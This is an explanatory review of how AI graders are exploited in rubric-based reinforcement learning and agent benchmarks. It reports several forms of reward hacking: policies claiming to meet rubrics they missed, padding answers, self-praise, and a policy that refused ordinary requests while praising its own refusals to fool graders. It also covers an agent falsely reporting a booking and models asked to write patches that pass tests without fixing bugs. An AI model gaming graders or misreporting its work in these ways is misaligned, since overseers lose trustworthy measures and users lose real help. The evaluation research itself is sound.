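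In *OPD Before RL* (2026), the policy learned to say that its answers satisfied the rubric even when they lacked the requested derivation or explanation, and the grader could still score these answers highly. After 600 training steps, all eight answers received full credit in 41.2% of groups, so the policy learned nothing from those groups.

### When to stop

Because the decline starts late, stopping training in time would avoid most of it. But using the exploitation rate to decide when to stop requires three frontier models to regrade every criterion at every check. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore propose tracking the self-internalization gap instead, which needs only the policy and the rubrics.

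The idea is to measure how close the policy's ordinary answers have come to those it would write if it could see the rubric. At each check, the researchers put the rubric into the policy's instructions and sampled ten answers per prompt. They then calculated how probable the policy found each of these answers with the rubric in view, and how probable it found the same answer with only the user's prompt. The gap is the average difference in log-probability per token (a token is a word or part of a word):

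$$\Delta = \text{average of } \left[\,\ell_{\text{prompt only}} - \ell_{\text{with rubric}}\,\right]$$

If the average log-probability is −0.9 with the rubric and −1.3 without it, the gap is −0.4. Tokens are on average about two thirds as probable without the rubric, since $e^{-0.4}$ is 0.67. A gap of zero would mean that seeing the rubric no longer made a difference on average.

As the policy learns what the rubrics require, the gap between its ordinary answers and its rubric-guided ones moves towards zero. If it starts learning what raises the grader's score instead, its ordinary answers stop moving towards the rubric-guided ones. In both runs graded by GPT-4o-mini, the gap came closest to zero in the middle of training, then levelled off or widened. With GPT-OSS-120B as the grader, it kept closing until the end. In all four runs, the gap was closest to zero within 100 steps of the panel's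 highest score.

The signal works only if the rubric-guided answers stay good. If they got worse during training, the gap could close because the policy was approaching a bad target. Mahmoud and colleagues checked this in the two GPT-4o-mini runs. In medicine, the panel gave the rubric-guided answers about 0.81 on average throughout training, compared with 0.38 at most for the ordinary answers. Answer length doesn't seem to explain the signal. If it did, the gap should have closed further under the weak grader, where answers lengthened more, but that was the gap that stalled.

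Within each run, the gap and the panel's score had a correlation of 0.91 to 0.97, but any two measures that rise quickly and then level off will correlate strongly. The timing of the peaks is better evidence. For the three policy sizes, stopping at the gap's best point lost at most 0.13% of the panel's score, while stopping at the highest training score lost 0.45 to 1.81%, so using the gap gave a modest benefit. The gap also can't reveal problems that the rubric leaves out, because the rubric-guided answer is its target.

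### Was leniency the cause?

GPT-4o-mini made more false passes than GPT-OSS-120B but also more false fails, so it wasn't simply more lenient. In medicine, it probably erred more by failing good work than by passing bad work. The policy still exploited it. Exploitation seems to depend on whether a grader makes false passes that the policy can learn to trigger, and a grader can make many of those without being lenient overall.

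If GPT-4o-mini's grading errors were random, the policy's quality shouldn't have fallen while its training score rose. The policy should only have learned more slowly than it did from GPT-OSS-120B, because the error rates estimated earlier give GPT-4o-mini a Youden's J of about 0.6 in both fields, compared with about 0.8 for GPT-OSS-120B. A cleaner test of leniency would use the same grader model in two training runs, one with lenient instructions and one with strict ones.

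The panel is also a weak standard for judging GPT-OSS-120B, because that model matched human experts about as well as the panel did. The exploitation rates of 15 to 28% are therefore the least certain figures in the experiment. The evidence against GPT-4o-mini is stronger, because HealthBench confirmed the decline.

Mahmoud and colleagues had the resources for only one run per combination of grader, field and policy size. Identical set-ups can end very differently, and in the maths study that Gupta and Joshi cite, five of ten runs collapsed. But exploitation rose in all four runs with GPT-4o-mini (three policy sizes in medicine and one in science), which is unlikely to be luck. The finding that GPT-OSS-120B resists exploitation is based on only two runs.

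Other experiments give mixed results on how much the choice of grader matters. In *Judging the Judges: Confidence and Disagreement in Rubrics as Rewards*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base on the same medical rubrics with each of five graders. HealthBench scores rose from 0.257 before training to between 0.296 and 0.339 after it, so the spread between graders was about half the largest gain from training. In a shorter test that cut answers off at about 4,000 characters, the policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B scored only 0.208, below the untrained model, because it had learned to write so much that 97% of its answers reached the limit. A grader that is accurate on individual criteria can therefore still encourage bad habits, although here GPT-OSS-120B gave one rating for the whole rubric, and GPT-4o-mini did the final scoring.

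*QUBRIC* (2026) compared three training graders, from a 32-billion-parameter model to a leading commercial one, and found that they produced about equally good policies. All three may have been accurate enough to avoid the problem, whereas GPT-4o-mini wasn't. The paper's own explanation is that a grader's general ability matters less than whether it uses the rubric reliably and discriminatingly.

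### Adding a known bias

With an ordinary grader, researchers have to infer which flaw the policy is exploiting. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, avoided this by adding a flaw of their own. They used two graders, both Qwen3.5-27B. One scored the answer against the rubric, and the other checked only whether it contained a chosen feature. The policy's reward was

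$$\text{reward} = \text{rubric score} + 0.5 \times \text{feature present (1 or 0)}$$

The researchers recorded the rubric score and the bonus separately, so they could see when the policy began to earn the bonus at the expense of the rubric score. In a check of 24 training steps, the rubric score differed from human scores by an average of 0.095 on a 0-to-1 scale, so it was a reasonable but imperfect measure of quality.

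They trained Qwen3-4B on HealthBench and on VerInstruct, a set of instruction-following tasks, with one of four features in each run. They dated the start of hacking to the point where the reward had risen clearly above the rubric score and the feature had become common among the highest-scoring answers. Because "clearly" and "common" require judgment, they tried 12 combinations of thresholds and used the most frequent result.

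| Feature that earned the bonus | Dataset | Hacking began at step | Odds ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Polite or reassuring closing | HealthBench | 68 | 1.02 |
| Particular words | HealthBench | 91 | 0.91 |
| Particular words | VerInstruct | 116 | 1.09 |
| Three-part format | VerInstruct | 301 | 0.86 |
| Praise of its own answer | HealthBench | 460 | 0.57 |
| Praise of its own answer | VerInstruct | 478 | 0.53 |
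| Polite or reassuring closing | VerInstruct | never | – |
| Particular format | HealthBench | never | – |

An odds ratio above 1 means that, during the first 60 steps, before any hacking, the feature was more common in answers with a rubric score over 0.5 than in the rest. Wang and colleagues argue that policies learn to exploit a bias sooner when its feature is more common in good answers, because training on the rubric then makes the feature more common as a side effect. Self-praise was more common in poor answers and took the longest to spread. In the keyword experiments by Egashira and colleagues, a trigger's effect similarly depended on whether it appeared in answers that were better or worse than average.

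The order fits perfectly within each dataset, but each dataset has only three features. The fit was weaker in follow-up runs, where Wang and colleagues repeated two of the settings with bonuses of 0.3 and 1.0. At both bonus sizes, the three-part format had a higher odds ratio than the HealthBench words, yet the policy took over 180 steps longer to find it. Hacking came earlier with the larger bonus in both settings, moving from step 133 to step 70 for the words and from step 316 to step 262 for the format.

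How easily the policy can produce a feature affects how fast that feature spreads once hacking begins. When simply asked for each feature, Qwen3-4B produced the particular words every time but the format only 66% of the time. After hacking began, most features became at least 40 percentage points more common within 100 steps. The format spread much more slowly, and increasing the bonus didn't speed it up.

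Wang and colleagues suggest that the policy never found two of the biases because the features were too rare in those kinds of answer, and that longer training might have uncovered them. The harm also varied between biases. Training without a bonus raised the HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4. Training with a bonus for particular words raised it only to 44.4, and training with a bonus for self-praise lowered it to 36.1.

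These biases differ from leniency in the sense of a low bar, because the bonus is unrelated to any criterion and an answer can receive it on top of a full rubric score. A lenient reading can add at most the weight of the misread criterion, and the answer must usually meet at least part of that criterion. The experiment shows how a policy finds a reliable source of undeserved reward, but not how much damage a generous reading of a rubric would do.

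### Which false pass does a policy find first?

If rarity explains the biases that were never found, a false pass should be more dangerous the more often the policy already triggers it. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tested this on maths problems, where the grader compares an answer with a reference. Some graders accept worthless answers, such as a lone bracket or the words "Thought process:". The researchers multiplied how often the policy wrote such an answer by how often the grader accepted it, and called the result exposure:

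$$\text{exposure} = 256 \times p \times a$$

If a pattern appears in a share $p$ of the policy's answers and the grader wrongly passes those answers at rate $a$, the pattern is rewarded about $256pa$ times in a training step of 256 answers. A pattern that the grader always wrongly passes but that appears in only 1% of answers is rewarded about 2.6 times per step. One that the grader wrongly passes 70% of the time and that appears in 4% of answers is rewarded about 7.2 times, so the policy should learn it first.

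The untrained policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, wrote only 19 such answers out of 174,760, so Lyu and colleagues taught it 14 patterns in different amounts before training it against seven graders. The policy exploited the grader in 12 of the 36 main runs. In all 12, it first exploited the pattern with the highest exposure, while the pattern with the highest false-pass rate came first in only 6. One grader was right more often than another (97.9% against 93.3%) but accepted more of these patterns. On hard problems, policies exploited the more accurate grader in all three runs and the less accurate one in one of three.

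Policies exploited graders only on problems they could rarely solve. On these problems, a trick that passes is often the only success in its group of eight answers, so it gets an advantage of about 2.5. If six of the eight pass, each gets only about 0.5. On easy problems, honest answers earn most of the reward, and the trick gains little over them.

Lyu and colleagues' result may help explain why rubric graders are so easy to exploit. Small models routinely leave out half of a two-part criterion without being taught to, and GPT-4o-mini often gives credit for it, so Mahmoud and colleagues' policy was often rewarded for partial answers from the first training step. Medical and science rubrics are also hard for a small model to satisfy. But the link is only plausible, because Lyu and colleagues tested worthless answers to maths problems, not partial answers to rubrics.

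### Graders that reason

A grader that reasons before giving a verdict might be harder to exploit. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. They used GPT-OSS-120B as the standard and had it score answers to a wide range of requests on a scale of 0 to 9. They then trained smaller Qwen3 models to reproduce its scores. Some learned to give a score directly, while others also learned to imitate its written reasoning. The researchers used each of these graders to train three policies for up to 1,200 steps.

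Every policy trained with a direct-scoring grader ended up severely reward hacking. The training grader's scores approached the maximum, while GPT-OSS-120B's scores for the same answers fell. With larger direct-scoring graders, GPT-OSS-120B's scores peaked higher and fell later, but they still fell. With the 4- and 8-billion-parameter reasoning graders, GPT-OSS-120B's scores kept rising.

How well a grader agreed with GPT-OSS-120B beforehand didn't predict the outcome. A score of 100 in this table would mean perfect agreement.

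| Training grader | Agreement before use | GPT-OSS-120B's scores by the end of training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-14B, direct | 87.8 | fell |
| Qwen3-14B, direct, with rubrics | 89.7 | fell |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning learned without imitation | 86.0 | fell |
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning learned by imitation | 85.9 | high |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning learned by imitation | 89.3 | high |

Giving the direct grader a rubric for each request improved its agreement but didn't stop the hacking. Reasoning helped only when the grader had learned it from GPT-OSS-120B and reasoned at length. Graders trained on shorter reasoning produced worse policies.

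When the researchers read the answers, they found that the Llama-3.1-8B policy, trained with the 4-billion-parameter reasoning grader, had stopped doing what users asked. It refused ordinary requests and added text that justified the refusal and praised the answer. GPT-OSS-120B scored these answers highly, even after the researchers rewrote its instructions to target this strategy. The policy used it in all of the roughly 100 answers the researchers inspected.

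The trick also worked on a grader that had no part in training. On the creative-writing portion of Arena-Hard, a benchmark in which a model compares two answers, GPT-4.1 preferred this policy's output to Gemini 2.0 Flash's about 90% of the time. The policy, a small model that refused to write, ranked above Gemini 2.5 and just below OpenAI's o3. The other two policies scored lower on the benchmark.

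This policy, at least, still learned to hack its reward when trained against the reasoning graders, and its trick also fooled the evaluator. The small graders may have picked up GPT-OSS-120B's blind spots along with its standards when they learned to copy its reasoning, which would explain why the same trick worked on both. These graders gave one overall score, and being fooled by text aimed at the grader is a different fault from setting a low bar for a criterion. Still, the result weakens any argument that a policy has improved because a stronger grader gives it a higher score.

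That includes some of the evidence from Mahmoud and colleagues, who used GPT-OSS-120B as their strong training grader and GPT-4.1 to score HealthBench answers. Their panel of three models from different companies, each judging specific criteria, should be harder to fool with a single trick. Their runs were also shorter, at about 475 steps in medicine, while Liu, Yu and colleagues saw the sharpest rise in scores only after 700 to 1,000 steps. Steps in the two studies aren't the same size, but the exploitation rate under the strong grader may not stay steady in longer training.

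## Do graders reward answers that meet only the wording?

An AI grader can pass an answer even when its own written assessment says the answer missed the question. In 2026, a researcher checking thirty verdicts by hand found one such case. The grader was supposed to check for false claims about a particular subject, but the answer discussed a different one. The grader wrote that the answer failed to address the user's question, but passed it because it made no claims about the specified subject and therefore no false ones.

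The grader interpreted the answer correctly and followed the guidelines, which didn't require the answer to be about the right thing, presumably because nobody thought that needed writing down. Adding the requirement would fix this case, but some later answer will expose another omission. Eventually, whoever writes the guidelines has to foresee every exception or let the grader use its judgment.

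### Does literal grading hide failures?

The researcher concluded more broadly that the reported failure rate is a lower bound on the true rate if a grader favours the wording, and an upper bound if it favours the purpose. This would be useful if it were true, because readers of a benchmark result would know whether the reported rate was too low or too high.

It isn't true in general. Take the criterion's purpose as the standard, and suppose that graders make no other mistakes. The failure rates under the two readings then differ by

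$$f_{\text{wording}} - f_{\text{purpose}} = P(\text{fails only the wording}) - P(\text{fails only the purpose})$$

If all the disputed answers are like the off-topic one, which fails only the purpose, literal grading understates failure. This is likely when a criterion forbids something, since an answer can avoid the forbidden thing by being useless. But when a criterion demands something, an answer can achieve the purpose without the required words. In the ibuprofen example, the implied answer and the boilerplate cancel out, so the failure rate is the same under both readings. Even a prohibition can make literal grading fail a good answer. For example, "Does not mention a second anti-inflammatory" would fail an answer that warns the man never to take one.

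The upper bound also has a problem, because a grader that applies the purpose correctly gives the true failure rate. A grader overstates failure only if its standard is stricter than the author intended.

Literal readings sometimes make grading harsher. One answer in *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* reached the right conclusions and analyzed the right section of the law, but didn't give the section number. One examiner gave it 1.0 and the other two gave it 7.0 and 8.0. The three main AI graders scored it between these extremes, closer to the two generous examiners.

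Literal reading may also help explain why the AI graders in Rao and Callison-Burch's study gave lower marks than people did. The graders came closest to the human raters where a level's description referred to something visible in the text, and fell short where its meaning seemed to depend on the raters' habits. But shared training or a tendency to avoid top levels could also explain the low marks.

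### Better by the rubric, worse overall

Gaps in a rubric matter more once a policy trains on it. In the medical run that Mahmoud and colleagues graded with GPT-OSS-120B, their strong training grader, the policy's HealthBench score rose with no sign of growing exploitation. The three models on the reference panel then compared the final policy's answers with the untrained model's on 500 prompts, separately with and without the rubric. They preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they didn't.

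The rubric-free judges also rated each answer from 1 to 7 on five qualities and overall. The researchers repeated the comparison on HealthBench, and the last column gives the changes they found there. All changes come from unrounded ratings.

| Quality | Untrained | Trained | Change | Change on HealthBench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 | +0.84 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 | −0.42 |
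| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 | −1.38 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 | −0.27 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 | +0.03 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 | −0.24 |

False passes can't explain this result, because the panel agreed that the trained model met more of the rubric. A stronger training grader reduces the loss in quality. Across the four runs, overall quality fell by 2.26 points in medicine with the weak grader and 0.95 with the strong one, and by 1.65 and 0.31 in science. But even the science model trained with the strong grader won only 37.6% of rubric-free comparisons.

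### What the rubrics asked for

Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the rubrics specified what to include far more fully than what to avoid. They had a model classify 12,956 criteria. An answer meets a presence-based criterion by containing something, such as a fact, a list, a disclaimer or a certain format, and an absence-based criterion by avoiding something, such as factual errors. The table shows each type's share of the rubric weight and how much of that weight the answers earned.

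| Type of criterion | Share of weight | Met before training | Met after training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **All presence-based** | **90.2%** | **27.6%** | **42.5%** |
| Specific facts | 49.4% | 21.1% | 33.7% |
| Safety disclaimers | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% |
| **All absence-based** | **8.6%** | **51.6%** | **49.6%** |
| No errors | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% |
| Nothing forbidden | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% |

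The imbalance is understandable, because a rubric writer can list the facts a good answer needs but not every way an answer could mislead or ramble.

Criteria that require safety disclaimers improved more than any other kind. They make up 8.4% of the weight but contributed about a fifth of the total gain. A typical one requires the answer to advise consulting a healthcare provider before taking any action, and a stock sentence meets it whatever the rest of the answer recommends. That advice is often appropriate, so the increase doesn't prove that the new disclaimers were empty. But the judges' safety ratings fell slightly while the disclaimers more than doubled.

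Style criteria have the same weakness. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a policy that opens every answer with a tidy bulleted summary. The summary satisfies "well-organized" regardless of the content, and the policy can earn credit for it on many prompts because such generic criteria appear in many rubrics.

The answers also grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters on average, and they contained more factual claims, including more incorrect ones. Mahmoud and colleagues compared answers to the same prompt at different points in training. Answers that met more presence-based criteria tended to make more claims (a correlation of 0.44) and more incorrect claims (0.20), but the share of claims that were incorrect had almost no relationship to the number of criteria met (−0.01). The additional errors therefore seem to come mostly from longer answers making more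 claims.

*Eat Your Precision* (Ryu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern with a newer training grader. After training, the share of presence-based criteria that answers met rose by 15.0 percentage points, while the share of absence-based criteria met fell by 3.2. Answers grew from 2,432 to 9,195 characters, and a judge working without a rubric preferred them to the untrained model's answers only 3.1% of the time. In one example, a user asks whether allergies cause coughing. The trained model answers, signs off with "Stay well!", and then starts again several times, listing the same three antihistamines four times.

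### Testing the cause

Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge that these patterns are correlational. Training could have made the answers longer and worse for some other reason. Shan and Shao describe linguistic reward hacking in general as a synthesis of the literature, not an established finding.

Ryu and colleagues raised the low weight of absence-based criteria, but the trained model's win rate rose only from 3.1% to 8.5%, and it fell slightly on HealthBench prompts. This suggests that the low weight was not the main problem. A higher weight doesn't add to the list of forbidden things, so the reward still doesn't penalize padding that no criterion mentions. When they instead changed the reward to include the share of sentences that were both necessary and correct, the win rate reached 68.0%, with only a small loss in the share of the rubric met.

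*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tests more directly what earns reward by editing the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and scoring them again. Naming a relevant item without analyzing it raised the reward by 7.3 points out of 100. Deleting the key recommendation lowered it by only 0.9 points, a change no larger than that from a harmless paraphrase. A policy could therefore gain reward by dropping the most important advice and adding a medical term.

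The paper attributes the problem to how developers add up the verdicts. When the reward is a sum, an answer that misses the crucial decision can make up the points with easy extras. After Qwen3-4B was trained with such a reward, its HealthBench score rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on separate physician-written criteria fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Those criteria test whether the answer gets the decision right for the particular user. Asked about a baby with a fever, the trained model wrote more than 10,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which was not to bury the referral in text.

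The researchers then grouped the same criteria, keeping their wording, and gave credit for a group only if the answer met every criterion in it. The score on the physicians' criteria ended at 34.9, recovering about a third of the loss. Making the answers 42% shorter recovered almost nothing, so length alone doesn't explain the decline. Tripling the weight of critical criteria didn't help either.

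This explanation is compatible with the one from Mahmoud and colleagues. Presence-based criteria offer points that are easy to earn, and adding the points up lets them replace points that are harder to earn. Grouping only partly fixes each problem, which may be why it recovered only a third of the loss. The reward is still a sum over groups, so extra material can still raise it, and grouping adds no penalty for faults that the criteria don't mention.

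### Did the judges' instructions decide the result?

The rubric-free judges had criteria too. Mahmoud and colleagues told them to rate conciseness and relevance, pay special attention to false claims, and rank a long list with several errors below a shorter, accurate answer. The judges scored factual correctness by the number of errors, giving a 5 for one or two, a 3 for three or four, and a 1 for five or more. An answer that tripled in length with the same error rate would therefore lose points. These instructions explain part of the judges' preference for the untrained model.

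Two findings count against dismissing the result on these grounds. Each of the three judges separately preferred the untrained model, on 68 to 73% of prompts. The pattern also appeared, though much more weakly, on HealthBench, where physicians wrote the rubrics and absence-based criteria carry 22.5% of the weight. There, the majority of rubric-free judges preferred the untrained model on 57% of the 718 prompts without a tie.

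The agreement between the three judges is less reassuring because they all read the same instructions. *PReMISE* (2026) makes the general point that judges can agree on a flawed interpretation. Ryu and colleagues found that changing the instructions can reverse the outcome. One of their policies, trained with a different reward, beat the untrained model in 20.7% of comparisons under the original instructions and in 88.6% under another research group's. They didn't test the ordinary rubric-trained policy under the second set, so it's unclear how much its 3.1% win rate depends on the original instructions.

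*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* used two judges and its own instructions, which also mentioned unnecessary length. This table shows how often each judge preferred the untrained model, excluding ties and inconsistent verdicts.

| Field | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GPT-5.6-luna |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Medicine | 65.7% | 93.6% |
| Science | 1.2% | 90.3% |
| Dialogue | 24.3% | 44.9% |
| Writing | 0.0% | 1.4% |

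Medicine was the only area where both judges preferred the untrained model. In writing, both overwhelmingly preferred the trained one, so training on a rubric doesn't always make answers worse overall. In science, the judges gave different weight to extra completeness. DeepSeek-V4-Pro usually chose the trained model's answers, but in a separate assessment it almost never rated them as free of padding and repetition.

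*When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) describes the same difficulty in rubric grading. If a rubric doesn't specify how to weigh safety against brevity, one permissible weighting can favor the first of two answers by 0.70 to 0.30, and another can favor the second by the same margin. The judge has to choose a weighting, and its verdict doesn't record which one it used. A preference given without a rubric depends on a similar choice, so it isn't a neutral measure of quality.

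The best evidence that the medical answers got worse is therefore the drop in their scores on the physicians' separate criteria, which doesn't rely on an overall preference. A model applied those criteria, but it agreed with physicians nearly as well as they agreed with one another (0.62 versus 0.65 on the same measure).

### Wording or purpose?

A grader that scored answers against the purpose of the guidelines would fail both the off-topic answer and the ibuprofen boilerplate. Since no rubric can list every fault, this is a strong argument for letting graders consider that purpose.

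One way to avoid rewarding answers that meet only the wording is to write the general purpose into the rubric. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* added one criterion to every rubric, requiring the response to answer the question, stay in scope and suit the person asking. After training, the score on the physicians' criteria was 34.2, compared with 26.0 without the added criterion, and the HealthBench score was no lower. The added criterion covers nearly the same things as the physicians' criteria, so the improvement isn't surprising.

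Ryu and colleagues had less success with two general criteria, one requiring every part of the answer to be necessary and the other requiring every claim to be correct. The win rate rose only from 3.1% to 4.3%. The criteria's weights may explain the difference. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, the added criterion had between a fifth and a half of the combined weight of the original criteria, so a policy couldn't easily make up for failing it.

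The main objection is that graders apply such broad criteria unreliably. The training grader in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* failed 54.0% of the untrained model's answers on the added criterion. DeepSeek-V4-Pro reviewed a sample of these fails and judged 52.0% unwarranted. If the sample was representative, the grader wrongly failed more than a quarter of all the answers. It also barely responded when the key sentence was missing, one of the faults that matter most. It failed 57.1% of answers with that sentence deleted and 56.3% of answers that had only been paraphrased. It caught inappropriate advice more often, failing 80.5% of answers to which the researchers had added some.

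A grader that reads for purpose can also penalize a good answer that the criterion's author didn't expect. Suppose a criterion asks for "an alternative to daily ibuprofen", and an answer recommends physiotherapy. The wording allows this, but a grader that assumes the author wanted another painkiller would fail it, even though physiotherapy might be better for the man's back. The unwarranted fails above are the closest measurement of this risk, although they concern ordinary answers. AI agents make the problem harder, because an unexpected route to a goal may be either a clever solution or a loophole.

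Discretion also makes a grader's choices harder to see. Gur-Arieh and colleagues add that when a model settles borderline cases, researchers lose a chance to improve their criteria, because they discover what they meant by working through such cases. With the off-topic answer, for example, the grader followed the wording and explained why, so the researcher could see the gap in the guidelines. If the grader had quietly failed the answer, its verdict would have been better, but the gap would have remained.

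Literal grading is also more predictable, since anyone can check a verdict against the text. In *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (2026), graders agreed better with human scores in most of the settings tested when the researchers fixed the interpretation of each criterion in advance, required supporting evidence from the text and adjusted the scores to the human scale. Fixing the interpretation lets people settle a criterion's purpose before grading begins, so the grader doesn't have to guess it for each answer, but this only works for the cases they foresee.

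Whether a grader should read a rubric literally or by its purpose depends on what the scores are for. In training, the model keeps finding answers that satisfy the wording but miss the purpose, so a purely literal grader becomes less trustworthy over time. Wrongly failing an answer does less harm in training than in an exam, and the added criterion improved training even though roughly half of its reviewed fails were wrong. In an exam, a student who wrongly loses marks needs a written rule to appeal to, so a literal reading is better as long as someone reads the grader's explanations and corrects the rubric when an off-topic answer passes.

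## How strict should the grading of AI agents' work be?

A grader of AI agents' work should be strict about the result the task specifies and lenient about whatever the task leaves open. An agent may spend hours reading files, running programs and changing things, and its instructions seldom cover every requirement or every acceptable way to meet one.

The grader also has to check the right evidence. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the transcript, which records everything the agent wrote and did, from the outcome, which is the state the agent leaves behind. An agent can end its transcript with "Your flight has been booked" when the airline's database contains no reservation. A grader that reads only that message will pass the agent, however strict its criteria are.

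A grader that reads the whole transcript can be too strict and fail a good result because the agent took an unusual path. Anthropic recommends grading what the agent produced rather than the path it took, because agents regularly find valid approaches that the test's designers didn't expect. But the path matters when a wrong step could do harm. In Anthropic's example of a refund task, the grader requires the agent to verify the customer's identity, because a correct refund to an unverified person is still a failure.

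### One bug report, three graders

In a hypothetical case, a company's software exports monthly reports, and one shows the date 04/03/2026. The American office means April 3, but the German office reads it as 4 March. A user asks for exported dates that nobody can misread. An agent receives this request and the program's code, and returns a patch (a set of changes to the code).

The programmer who originally fixed the bug wrote a function called `iso_date`, which turns the date into 2026-04-03, and used it for both kinds of export, spreadsheet and PDF. Three graders could judge the agent's patch:

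- Narrow tests call `iso_date` and check that it returns exactly 2026-04-03.
- Loose tests export the report from the complaint as a spreadsheet and check that 04/03/2026 no longer appears.
- A rubric has two equally weighted criteria: nobody can misread a date in a spreadsheet export, and nobody can misread a date in a PDF export.

| Patch | Narrow tests | Loose tests | Rubric |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
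| Adds `iso_date` and uses it in both exports | pass | pass | 1.0 |
| Writes "3 April 2026" in both exports | fail | pass | 1.0 |
| Adds `iso_date` but uses it only in the spreadsheet | pass | pass | 0.5 |
| Replaces only the one date in the complaint | fail | pass | 0 or 1.0 |

The narrow tests reject the second patch, which does everything the user asked, because they require a function name and format that nobody gave the agent. They also accept the third patch, which leaves the PDF as confusing as before. Tests can therefore be too strict about one thing and too lenient about another.

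The rubric handles both of these patches correctly, but its score for the last one depends on what the grader can see. A grader that has only the exported files from the complaint will see nothing wrong with the dates and give the patch 1.0, but one that reads the code or exports a second report will give it 0.

Whoever wrote the rubric had to know that the program also exports PDFs, which the complaint doesn't mention. It is fair to require the agent to know this too, because it can find out by reading the code. It would be unfair to require a particular name for a function that doesn't exist yet, because the agent has no way to find that name.

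### Tests that reject good work

Real benchmarks contain narrow tests too. SWE-bench Verified takes 500 problems from open-source Python projects and grades an agent's patch with the tests that came with the original fix. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that its model o3 did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138. In 35.5%, the tests enforced particular implementation details and so rejected many working patches. In 18.8%, the tests checked for functionality that the description never asked for. The other 5.1% had miscellaneous flaws.

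One task asks for a diagram tool to read Python's type hints. Its tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the description doesn't mention, so many valid solutions fail with an import error. In another task, the original fix solved three problems with a mathematical function, and the tests check all three, but the description covers only one.

Strict tests like these measure memory as well as skill, because they favor models that have memorized the original fix. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. The tests for one of them required a new parameter that the description didn't explicitly call for, and the model's reasoning included information about that parameter from the project's release notes.

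The 138 problems were unusually hard, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. But 82 flawed problems would be at least 16% of all 500, more than the 5 to 10% estimated by Epoch AI, a research organization. OpenAI's engineers may have defined flaws more broadly. Even so, the best published score at the time was 80.9%, so flawed tests could account for most of the remaining 19.1%.

Anthropic describes rigid grading in other kinds of agent work. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, which asks agents to reproduce the results of published research. An Anthropic researcher found that the grader had rejected "96.12" because it expected "96.124991…", that some instructions were ambiguous, and that some tasks involved randomness that made an exact match impossible. After corrections and with a less restrictive set-up, the model scored 95%. Anthropic doesn't separate the effects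 of the grading and the new set-up.

In another benchmark, the instructions were to reach a stated score, but the grader passed only agents that exceeded it. An agent that followed the instructions and stopped at that score failed, while one that ignored the target could pass. An incorrect passing threshold can therefore change which of two agents looks better, as well as lower both scores.

Anthropic's example from a simulated airline is harder to judge. Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the booking policy and used it to help the customer. The model failed the written check, although Anthropic considers its solution better for the user. The airline might object, since companies write such policies partly to limit what customers can get. Grading by the purpose of the task would first require knowing whose purpose counts. Whether the fail was right seems to depend on whether the test was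 meant to measure following the policy or serving the customer.

### Tests that accept poor work

METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) looks for the opposite error. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, recruited four maintainers (the programmers who decide which changes a project accepts) from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified. They reviewed 296 patches by five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. Of the patches, 265 had passed the tests. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each patch.

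The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had already accepted, and approved only 68% of them. METR treated this as the best achievable rate and divided every model's approval rate by it, so a model with 34% approval gets an adjusted 50%. Approval was on average 24 percentage points lower than the test scores after this adjustment, and 35 points lower without it. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass the tests.

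Only some of these are false passes. The maintainers rejected some patches because they didn't fix the problem or broke other code, which the tests should have caught. They rejected others for poor code quality, such as ignoring the project's conventions, which the tests didn't check. In the date example, a maintainer might reject a patch that repeats formatting code in twenty places, even though every exported date is right.

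Maintainers' fussiness about final details doesn't explain the gap, though. METR also counted a patch as good enough if the maintainer thought it was more than 80% of the way to being acceptable. About 85% of the human patches met this lower standard, but the models' scores were still roughly half their test scores.

The study is weaker evidence of what agents can achieve with feedback, because each model had one attempt, while human contributors usually revise their work. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and later models may do better.

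METR's maintainers also reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 problems, and found a valid patch for only one problem. OpenAI's audit used a different standard, which may partly explain why its results seem inconsistent with these. METR's maintainers were deciding whether to accept a patch, so they could reject one that worked but was badly written. A patch can also fail flawed tests and be wrong for another reason. With only 27 problems, the true share with a valid patch could plausibly be as high as 19%.

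A test that accepts bad patches does little harm if agents never write them. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) measured both what tests accept and what agents submit. To find out what tests accept, Rajan asked models to write patches that would pass without properly fixing the problem, then ran each one alongside the reference patch, the original human fix. Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded on 22.4% of 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks. The newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 succeeded on 57.8%, or 32.0% when it couldn't see part of the reference patch. How loose the tests look therefore depends on which model tries to get past them and how much of the reference patch it can see.

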